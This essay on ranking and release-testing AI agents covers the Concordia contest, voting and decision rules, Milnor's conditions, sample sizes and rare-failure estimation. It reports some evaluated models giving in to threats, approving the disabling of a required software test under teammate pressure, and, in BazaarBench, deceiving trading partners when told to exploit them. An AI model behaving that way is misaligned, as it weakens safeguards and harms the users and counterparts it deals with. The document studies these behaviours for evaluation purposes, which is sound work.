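Even when the share of scores being averaged is fixed, the result depends on the partner distribution. In the three-agent example, the average over the worst 20 per cent favours A when exploiters make up 10 per cent of partners, but favours B once they pass 11.4 per cent. A's 20th-percentile score stays at 90 until exploiters pass 20 per cent, then drops straight to 10. The earlier example, with 15 exploiters in 100 conversations, gave a range of about 9 to 24 per cent for the share of exploiters, which includes both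 thresholds.

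## The Concordia contest: ranking language-model agents by several rules

Language-model agents talk to their partners, so a test of them can include promises, persuasion and threats. In late 2024, researchers ran a public contest for such agents at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) ranks the agents by several rules, so readers can compare the effects of changing the rule and changing the partners.

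### Copies in the majority and in the minority

Concordia is a text-based simulation. An agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it wants to do, and a language model called the Game Master decides what happens. The contest had five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose a pub, although they prefer different ones and some close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
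- Workers decide whether to strike.
- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.

Teams practised on public scenarios for about two months. The evaluation then used 14 scenarios that they had not seen.

Each scenario mixed the tested agent with background characters the organisers had designed. In *resident* scenarios, copies of the agent were the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders do not. In *visitor* scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with customs it had not set. Visitor scenarios matter because an agent may cooperate well only with its own copies, like the Overcooked agents that learn by self-play. At least two teams designed their agents around this split. One agent tried to detect and cooperate with its copies,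 and another tried to recognise which kind of scenario it was in. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo rating.

### What a good score means

The organisers chose situations in which an agent does well for itself only by finding gains it can share with others. Most of the partners were willing to cooperate, though some were stubborn and some cooperated only under certain conditions. These choices let the organisers use an agent's own returns to measure its cooperation. A few evaluation scenarios had uncooperative partners, but a high score is mainly evidence that an agent does well with partners who will cooperate if it approaches them well.

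With other partners, the same measure can favour the opposite behaviour. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets with 100 trading agents, 20 of them controlled by the model under test. When instructed to exploit other traders, those 20 raised their average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, mostly by selling items they had never held. A ranking by earnings would therefore place the dishonest version of the agent higher.

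Contest scores were scaled from 0, the lowest result theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. The average agent scored 0.426. In one scenario the average was close to 0.9, but in most it was much lower, and a need for persuasion, negotiation or coordination lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Part of the gap between 0.426 and 1 may have been impossible to close, because even the best response to a stubborn partner can fall short of the theoretical maximum.

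By Elo, 15 agents rank above a ready-made baseline called the rational agent, but only five did significantly better than it in the statistical model. The Elo ranking is consistent with the organisers' earlier results page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, which lists 15 submissions above the best baseline.

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suspect that the agents were overfitted to the practice scenarios, but harder evaluation scenarios could also explain the gap. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so their scores are out of date.

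### Four ways to rank the agents

The announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, promised a ranking by average returns. In the end the organisers relied mainly on Elo ratings, because randomised settings made the raw scores hard to compare. They also applied three voting rules from Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, which treats each task as a voter who ranks the agents. This example has the same pattern of votes as one in that paper, with five partners in place of five sports:

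| Partner | Highest score | Second | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | G | H |
| 2 | F | H | G |
| 3 | H | F | G |
| 4 | H | F | G |
| 5 | G | H | F |

Agent H scores higher than F with three of the five partners and higher than G with three. F scores higher than G with four.

**Elo** gives each agent a rating $r$ and predicts how often agent $i$ will finish ahead of agent $j$:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

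F and H each win six of their ten comparisons, so they get the same rating, 147 points above G. That gap implies that each beats G 70 per cent of the time, but the true figures are 80 per cent for F and 60 per cent for H.

**Copeland's method** gives an agent one point for each rival it beats head-to-head and half a point for each tie. H gets 2, F gets 1 and G gets 0.

**Ranked pairs** considers the head-to-head results from most to least decisive and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts F over G, then H over F and H over G, so the order is H, F, G.

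**Iterative maximal lotteries** uses the winning margins as payoffs in a zero-sum game in which two players each pick an agent, much as Nash averaging does with log-odds. The equilibrium puts all its probability on H, so H ranks first. The method then removes H and repeats the calculation for the others. Agents that beat one another in a cycle share a level, and their probabilities decide the order within it.

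None of these is a worst-case rule, because they use only the agents' ranking with each partner. In the table of agents A, B and C, A scores highest with two of the three partners, so all four rules choose it. They would still choose A if its score with the exploiter fell from 10 to minus a million. If the exploiter is listed three times, all four switch to B, while the equal-weight average chooses C. Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries are protected against copies of an agent but not of a partner. Lanctot and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it lets testers decide how much each task counts.

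Lanctot and colleagues also tested how well such rankings predict new results, using 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. They used most of the games to rank the players, then predicted the finishing order in the rest. Copeland's method had the smallest errors, significantly smaller than Elo's. But the held-out games came from the same pool of players, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well the methods would predict results with entirely new partners.

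### New partners, new winner

Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents led under every ranking method. That is true of the final round, in which the five agents with the highest Elo ratings and the rational agent played one another. It is not true of the first round, as these ranks show:

| Agent | First round: Elo | First round: Copeland | First round: maximal lotteries | First round: run by run | Final: Elo | Final: three voting rules |
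|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| Fluffy Agent | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| Taehun Cha's agent | 4 | 2= | 4 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4= | 3 | 3 |
| V2V Agent | 7 | 2= | 3 | 9 | – | – |
| Rational agent | 16 | 14= | 15= | 16= | 5 | 6 |

The run-by-run column also uses maximal lotteries, but treats each run of a scenario as a separate election instead of combining the runs first. Separating the runs moved some agents further in the ranking than changing the voting rule did. Taehun Cha's agent, the eventual winner, was joint second under Copeland's method and 13th in the run-by-run column.

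The first-round table that Smith and colleagues label "ranked pairs" is probably mislabeled. Megamind's Copeland score was 25, so it beat all 25 other agents head-to-head. Ranked pairs always puts such an agent alone in first place, but the table shows Megamind tied with Super Agent. The table's scores add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores must, so they may be Copeland scores from a different set of votes.

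The ranking changed more when the partners changed. Elo, Copeland's method and maximal lotteries all ranked Megamind first when its partners were the organisers' characters. With the other finalists as partners, it lost head-to-head to three agents it had beaten before, and Elo ranked it below the baseline. The first-round ratings implied that it would finish ahead of Cha's agent 53 per cent of the time, and the final-round ratings implied 32 per cent. Luck may explain some of this change, since Megamind's first-round lead was small.

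All three rules ranked Megamind first, so its win did not depend on which of them the organisers used to combine the scores. But the rules all used the same results, so their agreement was not evidence of how agents would score with other partners. Megamind chose one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while Cha's agent looked for common ground while still considering its own profit. Megamind's approach may work better with the organisers' characters than with other contestants' agents, but this is a guess.

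### Current models and a pushy teammate

Wu and colleagues, whose teamwork test from November 2026 includes saboteurs and rule-breakers, report scores for eight kinds of teamwork problem. If we treat these as eight kinds of partner, we can compare the mean with the worst score and the largest regret. One kind is a teammate who pushes for its own split of some shared resources and threatens to leave. The table gives results for the four highest-scoring models with and without it, measuring regret against the best of all 19 models on each problem:

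| Model | Mean, all eight | Worst, all eight | Largest regret, all eight | Mean, without pushy teammate | Worst, without | Largest regret, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 30 | 27 | 83.3 | 53 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 16 | 37 | 85.1 | 43 | 14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 | 19 | 34 | 82.4 | 37 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.1 | 8 | 45 | 80.1 | 56 | 34 |

With all eight kinds of partner included, Gemini 4 Argon ranks first by every rule, though its lead in the mean is negligible. If the pushy teammate is excluded, GPT-6 Astra has the highest mean and the smallest maximum regret, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest worst score. Opus would also rank first under a percentile score that ignores one kind of partner in eight, even with the pushy teammate included, because its lowest score is with that teammate. The gap between 56 and 53 is small for a test with at most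 30 tasks of each kind, so the order of the agents with those scores could easily change.

There is a case for leaving out the pushy teammate, or at least scoring it differently. A model gets 0 for giving in, 0.5 for holding firm without full success, and 1 only if it meets every criterion, including getting the best possible deal. In one task, two groups share supplies for a camping trip, and the other group's leader claims the water and firewood for a sick grandfather. Opus proposed the best split, worth 39 points to the two groups combined, then accepted one worth 37 when the leader threatened to walk away. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 6 per cent of runs when the teammate behaved normally and in 81 per cent under pressure. Even so, their deals under pressure earned on average 95 per cent of the joint points available.

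Giving up two points in 39 to avoid conflict may be harmless for an assistant that works within a team, but in an agent that buys on a user's behalf, the same habit gives every seller a reason to threaten to leave. The developer therefore has to decide what the agent is for before deciding how much weight to give this partner in the score.

Models that look equally safe with one partner can also behave differently with more. In a software task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Neither Claude Fable 5.1 nor GPT-6 Astra ever approved when one teammate asked. When sixteen teammates backed the request, Fable approved in 11 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Opus approved in 22 per cent of runs with one requester and in 43 to 48 per cent with four or more.

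*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested language models in a game where a group must contribute enough money or risk losing what each player has kept. When the partners gave fixed amounts, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models contributed. The level of risk made almost no difference. When two models played in the same group, whether the group contributed enough depended on which models were paired. Grok 4.20 contributed the most and earned less than each model it was paired with, so a ranking by earnings would put it last.

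Evidence on whether current models can coordinate with strangers is mixed. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), different models wrote programs to play cooperative games, including a newer version of Overcooked. Programs by different models mostly worked well together, and pairs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, although some other pairs did worse than copies of one program playing together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents in much simpler games and found that frontier models struggled to coordinate, largely because they reasoned poorly about what their partners believed. Writing a program in advance is a different task from responding to a partner during play, so a good result on the first is weak evidence for releasing an agent that has to do the second.

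## Milnor's conditions: what each rule gives up

In the earlier cases, different rules often chose different agents from the same scores. John Milnor explained why in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND memorandum published in the collection *Decision Processes* in 1954. He listed conditions that one might expect a reasonable rule to meet, then worked out which of them each of four rules meets: equal weights (Laplace), maximin (Wald), the mixture of best and worst scores (Hurwicz) and minimax regret (Savage). In a review of *Decision Processes*, Suppes (1955) reported that none of the four rules meets every condition, but a suitable subset of the conditions characterises each rule.

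### The ten conditions

Milnor wrote about acts and states of nature, which are agents and partners here. All four rules meet six of his conditions:

- **Ordering:** the rule ranks the agents from best to worst, with ties but no cycles.
- **Symmetry:** the labels of agents and partners make no difference.
- **Domination:** an agent that scores higher than another with every partner ranks above it.
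- **Continuity:** a tiny change in the scores cannot reverse a clear preference.
- **Linearity:** multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, makes no difference.
- **Weak new-candidate condition:** a new agent doesn't change how the others rank if, with every partner, some existing agent does at least as well.

The rules differ on the other four, which Milnor called column duplication, column linearity, row adjunction and convexity:

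- **Copies:** adding an exact copy of a partner does not change the ranking.
- **Bonus:** adding the same number to every agent's score with one partner does not change the ranking.
- **New candidates:** adding any agent at all leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.
- **Mixing:** if two agents tie, tossing a coin to choose between them is no worse than using either one.

| Condition | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
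|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bonus | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

*Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) sets out the conditions that single out each of the first three rules. Only equal weights satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination, bonus and new candidates. Replacing bonus with continuity, copies and mixing leaves only maximin. Then replacing mixing with linearity leaves only Hurwicz's rule, with the degree of optimism left open. The conditions for minimax regret are ordering, symmetry, domination, continuity, copies, mixing, bonus and the weak new-candidate condition. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives a later version of the minimax regret result.

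### Why no rule meets them all

An example shows the conflict. With two partners, agent J scores 3 and 0, and agent K scores 0 and 3. Their scores differ only in order, so by symmetry they tie. Adding a copy of the second partner changes J's scores to 3, 0, 0 and K's to 0, 3, 3. If copies make no difference, J and K still tie.

The bonus condition leads to a different answer. Suppose another agent scores 1, 2, 0. Taking one point from both this agent's and J's scores with the first partner leaves 0, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 0. These differ only in which partner gives the 2, so they tie. Under the bonus condition, the deduction doesn't change the ranking, so the original scores tie too. By the same method, 1, 2, 0 ties with 1, 1, 1, so J ties with an agent that scores 1 with everyone. Similar steps, through 2, 1, 3, show that K ties with an agent that scores 2 with everyone. Scoring 2 with everyone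 dominates scoring 1 with everyone, so K must rank above J, which contradicts the tie between them.

The argument adds extra agents, so it also assumes that they don't affect how J compares with K. A rule that keeps ordering, symmetry and domination must therefore give up at least one of the copies, bonus and new candidates conditions. Equal weighting gives up copies, maximin and Hurwicz's rule give up bonus, and minimax regret gives up new candidates.

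It is less obvious why maximin follows from conditions that don't assume pessimism. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) goes through the first part of the argument, a theorem by Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. If a rule ranks agents consistently, treats partners symmetrically, respects domination and ignores copies, only an agent's best and worst scores can affect its rank. Agent A's score with the error-prone partner could then fall from 90 to 11 without changing its rank.

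The mixing condition then makes the best score irrelevant too. Agents that score 0, 0, 8 and 0, 8, 0 tie by symmetry. A coin toss between them averages 0, 4, 4, which the mixing condition says is no worse than either agent. Since only the best and worst scores matter, a best score of 4 is as good as a best score of 8. Repeating the step extends this to 2, then 1, and by continuity the best score does not affect the ranking. A developer who will release a single version to everybody has little reason to accept a condition about coin tosses, and without that condition this argument for looking only at the worst score fails.

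Symmetry matters as well. Puppe and Schlag show that the conditions no longer single out maximin if the possible scores with some partners are always below those with others. In the three-agent table, scores with the exploiter run from 10 to 40 and the others from 50 to 100. If no agent could ever score outside these ranges, swapping the exploiter's scores with another partner's would be impossible, so symmetry would not apply to that pair. A rule that ignored the exploiter and took the worst of the other two scores would then also meet Milnor's conditions, and it would choose A. In practice the ranges overlap, because a bad enough agent can score badly with any partner.

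### The reversals in the three-agent table

Each of the three failures changes the choice in the three-agent table. The first appeared in the section on Axelrod's tournaments, where copying the exploiter moved the highest equal-weight average from A to C and then to B. The second occurs when every agent's score with the exploiter rises by 30. The third occurs when the original table gains a fourth candidate, D, which scores 0 with the ordinary and error-prone partners and 80 with the exploiter.

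| Agent | Worst score | Worst score after the bonus | Largest regret | Largest regret with D present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 25 | 55 | 20 | 55 |
| D | – | – | – | 100 |

The bonus changes the maximin choice from B to C, although it leaves the differences between the agents' scores with each partner unchanged. B's lowest score is now with the ordinary and error-prone partners, where it scores below C.

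Adding D moves the minimax-regret choice from C to B. D raises the benchmark with the exploiter from 40 to 80, which adds 40 to the other three agents' regret with that partner. C's largest regret rises to 55, while B's stays at 50 because it occurs with the ordinary partner. D has the largest regret of the four, so the rule would never select it as the single agent to release. But if the developer can assign agents at random, the mixture with the smallest largest regret uses C in 20 encounters out of 27 and D in the other 7.

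### Which failures matter in a test

How much each condition matters depends on the application. TU Delft's lecture slides treat new candidates as particularly important for their field, the bonus condition as less important and copies as unimportant, so they favour equal weights. Copies are a more serious problem in partner tests, because a tester can include them without noticing. Grouping similar partners and giving each group a fixed weight removes much of the problem, but someone still has to decide which partners are similar.

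Ignoring copies completely also has a drawback. By symmetry, J's scores of 3, 0, 0 are as good as 0, 0, 3. K's scores of 0, 3, 3 equal those with the first and third partners and are higher with the second. But if copies make no difference, K ties with J, so its advantage doesn't count. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* points out that this conflicts with a stronger form of domination, on which an agent should rank higher if it does better with one partner and no worse with any other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, reached similar conclusions by a different argument. So under any rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry and the stronger form of domination, not just equal weighting, the ranking can depend on how a tester divides up the partners.

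An earlier section dealt with the hopeless partner by comparing the next-lowest scores when agents tie. This rule satisfies the stronger condition, but it makes maximin sensitive to copies. With two partners, J and K tie because each scores 0 with one partner and 3 with the other. Adding a copy of the partner with whom J scores 0 and K scores 3 makes J's scores 0, 0, 3 and K's 0, 3, 3, so K wins on the next-lowest score. Maskin shows that this refined rule suits a tester who trusts only the order of the scores and wants to disregard any partner with whom all the agents score the same.

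Whether the bonus reversal is a fault depends on where the 30 points come from. Suppose they represent insurance that repays part of what users lose to exploiters, whichever agent the company releases. If the aim is to keep everyone's result above some level, the move from B to C makes sense, because the exploiter does less harm and the company has less need for an agent that is guarded with everybody. But if the test designer starts every encounter with the exploiter at 30 points instead of 0, the choice changes only because of a scoring convention. Before using maximin, a tester has to check that a given score means the same thing with each partner.

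Puppe and Schlag find the bonus condition has little intuitive appeal, and replace it with one the statistician Herman Chernoff used in 1954. Suppose human staff take over half of all conversations, chosen at random, and score 60 with the ordinary and error-prone partners and 90 with the exploiter. Under Chernoff's condition, the staff's results should not affect the choice of agent, because they are the same whichever agent handles the other half. But they change maximin's choice from B to C, because B's worst overall average is 55 and C's is 57.5.

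Chernoff also objected to the new-candidate reversal. Savage compared it to telling a butcher that you will have duck instead of chicken because there are geese. Savage agreed that a rule that allows this cannot be selecting the best option, but replied that nobody had claimed it does, and that it is only a rule of thumb. He found the reversal natural for a group. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose is available. A release committee could do the same, since a member who expects mostly exploiters gives up more by accepting C once D exists.

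D also shows that a score of 80 with the exploiter is possible. If the developer had measured regret against the true best response from the start, and that response scores 100, 90 and 80 with the three partners, the choice would have been B both before and after D arrived. The choice can still reverse when the benchmark is an estimate, as it usually is in practice. For example, longer training could raise a specialist's score with the exploiter from 40 to 80, which would move the choice from C to B, as D's arrival did.

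A developer can prevent this by fixing the benchmark before comparing candidates, though this risks keeping a benchmark that is too low. A fixed benchmark is consistent with Milnor's result because it adds information that is not in the table of scores. If every candidate scores the same with two partners but the partners' benchmarks differ, the rule can count those partners differently, so it no longer treats partners symmetrically.

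### Whether to state probabilities

Savage preferred to assign probabilities and average. He based this on the *sure-thing principle*, which he illustrated with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. The principle also says that someone who prefers one option if an event happens, and is indifferent if it doesn't, should prefer that option overall unless the event is virtually impossible.

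Maximin violates this principle. In the three-agent table with the hopeless partner added, every agent scores 5 with that partner. A tester using maximin prefers B if the partner is not the hopeless one and is indifferent if it is, so the tester should prefer B overall, but under maximin the agents tie.

Savage argued that anyone who ranks options consistently and obeys the principle has, in effect, assigned probabilities to the states. On this view, a developer should state those probabilities so that others can examine them. An expected score with stated weights also avoids all three reversals. A copied partner splits the original's probability with it, a bonus raises every agent's average equally, and a new candidate doesn't change the other agents' averages. The expected score gives up the symmetry condition, since partners with different probabilities are not interchangeable.

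The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example of what can go wrong when a rule ignores probabilities. Someone offers you a deal about a bag whose contents you don't know. You pay a penny if it contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with certain initials in green ink, and receive a million pounds otherwise. Maximin rejects the deal. Minimax regret accepts it, because the most you can regret is a penny. The example therefore counts against only maximin among the rules that ignore probabilities.

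Savage proposed finding out what people believe by offering them choices, but the probabilities obtained this way may have no basis. To learn which of two eggs someone thinks is more likely to be good, one could offer them a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good. A fraud specialist could make similar choices about exploiters, which would give a probability even for a product that has never had a user. But that number might reflect only the need to answer. Savage conceded part of this point, writing that minimax rules have some use where vagueness about probabilities becomes "overwhelming", though by 1971 he had lost faith in those rules.

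Equal weights don't resolve the dispute, because they depend on how the tester divides the partners. If the tester lists "exploiters" as one kind of partner, exploiters get one third of the weight in the three-agent table. If the tester lists phishers and blackmailers separately, exploiters get half. Even with no evidence about how common exploiters are, a developer has to choose between these lists, and that choice is itself a judgment about probability.

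### Later defences of minimax regret

Later work has mostly defended minimax regret by arguing that the new-candidate condition is too strong. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that whether a rule satisfies such an axiom is not enough to judge it, and that the context of the decision matters. It adds that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it. It therefore rejects Chernoff's view, shared more recently by Ken Binmore, that the reversal is a reason to dismiss the rule.

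The weak new-candidate condition also limits how easily someone could manipulate the choice. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that adding a dominated option never changes the ranking under minimax regret. To move the choice from C to B, a team needs an agent like D that scores higher with the exploiter than any existing candidate.

A closely related rule, *maximin joy*, lacks this protection. It measures how far an agent scores above the worst candidate with each partner, and selects the agent whose smallest advantage is largest. In the three-agent table it chooses C, whose smallest advantage is 15, against 0 for A and B. Adding a useless agent that scores 0 with every partner changes the choice to B. Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret and maximin joy follow from the same conditions except for one. Minimax regret ranks the existing agents the same way when a new agent is never the sole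 best with any partner, while maximin joy does so when the new agent is never the sole worst. Minimax regret's condition is safer for a release test, because anybody can submit a useless agent.

Puppe and Schlag also describe a case where minimax regret is a useful guide and maximin is not. A firm doesn't know what price its rival will charge. Each unit costs 1 to make, prices can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the single customer will pay up to 4 and buys from the cheaper firm. Maximin ranks prices 1 to 4 equally, because the firm makes no profit at any of them if the rival charges 0. Minimax regret selects 3, where the largest regret is one half.

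Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of the new-candidate condition to identify when a decision-maker perceives ambiguity. On this account, a developer whose choice changes when D appears doesn't have a single distribution in mind. This describes the behaviour clearly but doesn't show that it is wise. A developer can learn from an axiomatic characterisation only which conditions they must accept to arrive at the rule.

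The same trade-off remains when the developer has an ambiguity set instead of complete ignorance. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares the axioms behind the rules for that case. If the developer chooses by the worst expected score, the ranking doesn't depend on which other agents are available, but the rule satisfies only a weakened form of Chernoff's condition. Choosing by the largest expected regret satisfies the full condition but makes the ranking depend on the other agents.

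*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* adapts Stoye's axioms to decisions that depend on data. Its version of minimax regret uses one probability distribution for what the decision-maker will observe and a set of distributions for what remains unknown after each observation. For the agent that reads its partner's first message, the developer would need a single figure for how often suspicious messages arrive, which can be calculated from logs. The developer could leave the share of exploiters among their senders as a range.

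## Release decisions: sample sizes, thresholds and changing partners

The rules compared so far rank agents, but even the highest-ranked agent may be too unsafe to release. A developer also needs a pass mark and has to judge from a limited sample whether the agent reaches it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this decision called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY).

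### A pass mark for the lower limit

Their worked example is a medical audit. An agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether a scan was followed by kidney injury, and states how confident it is. The system accepts answers above a confidence cut-off and sends the rest to a clinician. The test cases are patient records, which don't react to the agent as partners do, but the statistics are the same for a sample of partners. The procedure has four steps:

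1. Define success and set the required success rate.
2. Run the agent on development cases, and choose the cheapest cut-off that beats the target by a safety margin.
3. Freeze the agent and the cut-off, then run them on held-out cases that played no part in the choice.
4. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the success rate, and pass the system only if this limit reaches the target.

The limit is deliberately cautious. At 95 per cent confidence, it should exceed the true success rate in at most one test in twenty.

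Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents with a target of 76 per cent, using 375 cases for development and another 375 for the final test. They assumed that clinicians resolve 90 per cent of the cases they receive. These are five of the results:

| Agent | Cases sent to a clinician | Estimated success | Lower limit | Clinician success needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
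| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | cannot pass |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 each answered 75.7 per cent of the development cases correctly without help, so a leaderboard would show them tied. GLM-5.2 needed the least human work and its estimate of 76.2 per cent was above the 76 per cent target, but it failed because its lower limit was 72.5 per cent. More testing is unlikely to change this result, because if the estimate stayed the same, the lower limit would not reach the target until the sample exceeded 100,000 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only because the system sent every case to a clinician.

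The safety margin was five percentage points, so GLM-5.2 must have reached at least 81 per cent on the development cases. It lost about five points on new cases. Some loss is normal when a developer picks the cut-off that looked best. Over a range of targets, 95 per cent of the chosen cut-offs passed the final test with the margin, compared with 46 per cent without it.

The clinician is also a partner here, but one that nobody tested. If clinicians resolved 85 per cent of their cases instead of 90, GPT-5.6 Luna would fail with no change to the agent. Chatrath and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A developer should therefore measure how often human reviewers succeed before relying on them.

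A success rate counts every failure equally. When some failures are much worse than others, READY allows a further condition on the tail average, which is the average loss over the worst cases. Before seeing the held-out results, the developer must fix how to measure a loss, what share of cases forms the tail, the highest acceptable tail average, and the confidence level. The agent passes only if an upper confidence limit on the tail average does not exceed that maximum.

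Testing that condition takes a lot of data. The worst 1 per cent of 375 cases is fewer than four cases. READY's standard method also estimates the upper limit by repeatedly resampling the observed cases, which cannot produce a loss larger than any in the sample. Suppose a severe failure loses 100 points and none occurs in 375 cases. Every resample has a tail average of zero, but the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8 per cent, which would make the average loss over the worst 1 per cent about 80. Chatrath and colleagues partly guard against this by reporting how many cases the tail contains and allowing a verdict of "insufficient evidence".

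### How many partners a test needs

For the lowest score in a test, the required sample size follows from a short calculation. Suppose a tester draws $n$ partners independently from the partner distribution, and consider the share $q$ of partners with whom the agent does worst. Each draw misses this group with probability $1-q$, so all $n$ draws miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. If at least one draw hits the group, at most a share $q$ of the distribution can score below the lowest score seen. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester therefore needs

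$$(1-q)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

With $q=0.05$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so the test needs 59 partners. With $q=0.01$ it is 298.1, so the test needs 299. With $q=0.001$, a limit of one partner in a thousand, the test needs 2,995 partners. The calculation makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

A tester who has tried 59 partners can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of partners in the distribution would give a score below the lowest one seen. For a product with ten million users, that is up to half a million people, and the tester does not know whether the agent would fail them slightly or catastrophically.

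If an agent must reach a minimum score with every tested partner, a single failure blocks its release. A tester can allow one failure by planning a larger test, with 93 partners instead of 59, or 473 instead of 299. Adding partners only after seeing a failure would weaken the guarantee, as would testing many versions of an agent and releasing whichever passes. An agent that fails with one partner in twenty has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing a test with 59 partners. If a developer tests ten such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 39 per cent.

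Repeated runs with the same partner don't count as new partners. Thirty conversations with each of ten partners give 300 results, but ten randomly drawn partners will include none of the worst 5 per cent about 60 per cent of the time, however many conversations the tester runs with each. The repeats make each partner's score more precise but give no information about other partners. Chatrath and colleagues therefore keep repeated runs of a case together, and treat a patient or customer with several cases as one unit when the claim is about patients or customers.

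Copies cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that all ran an early version of one model. Exchanges within such a team, however many there are, show only how that model works with itself. A developer who expects the model to meet other companies' agents has therefore sampled only one kind of partner.

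The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. If fraudsters never volunteer for tests, even a sample of a million volunteers would miss them. Similarly, a test with 299 simulated customers supports a claim only about the simulator's customers. In the customer-service study described earlier, the agent did better with some simulators than with people, and adding more simulated customers would not have closed that gap.

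### Failures too rare to appear in a test

By the same formula, ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million clean results. Rates this low still matter for popular products. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion users run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

One way to estimate such rates is *importance sampling*. The tester samples from an altered model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. If $p(y)$ is the original model's probability of response $y$ and $\tilde p(y)$ the altered model's, the estimate from $n$ responses is

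$$\hat P(\text{failure})=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,y_i\text{ fails}}\frac{p(y_i)}{\tilde p(y_i)}.$$

Suppose the altered model fails once in ten attempts, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those failing responses. The original's estimated failure rate is then one in a million, although the tester needed only a few hundred responses from the altered model to see dozens of failures.

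*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared this method with ordinary sampling on harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. The comparison can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no failure that rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of an altered one, and keeps shifting effort towards unfinished responses whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming.

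Testers with a limited budget can also focus on the steps of a task that matter most for the tail average. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) run a small pilot test, estimate how much the uncertainty at each step affects the tail average, and sample the influential steps more. In CliffWalking, a small grid game, their squared error was 76 per cent lower than with complete runs on the same budget, and 41 per cent lower than when they sampled steps according to how often the steps occur. For language models that checked financial answers in six calls, the error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with complete runs. The method requires restarting the task from any chosen step, which a tester can do with a simulated partner but not with a person. A pilot can also miss a rare bad outcome, so the version used for the financial checks uses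 part of its budget to sample the steps that occur most often.

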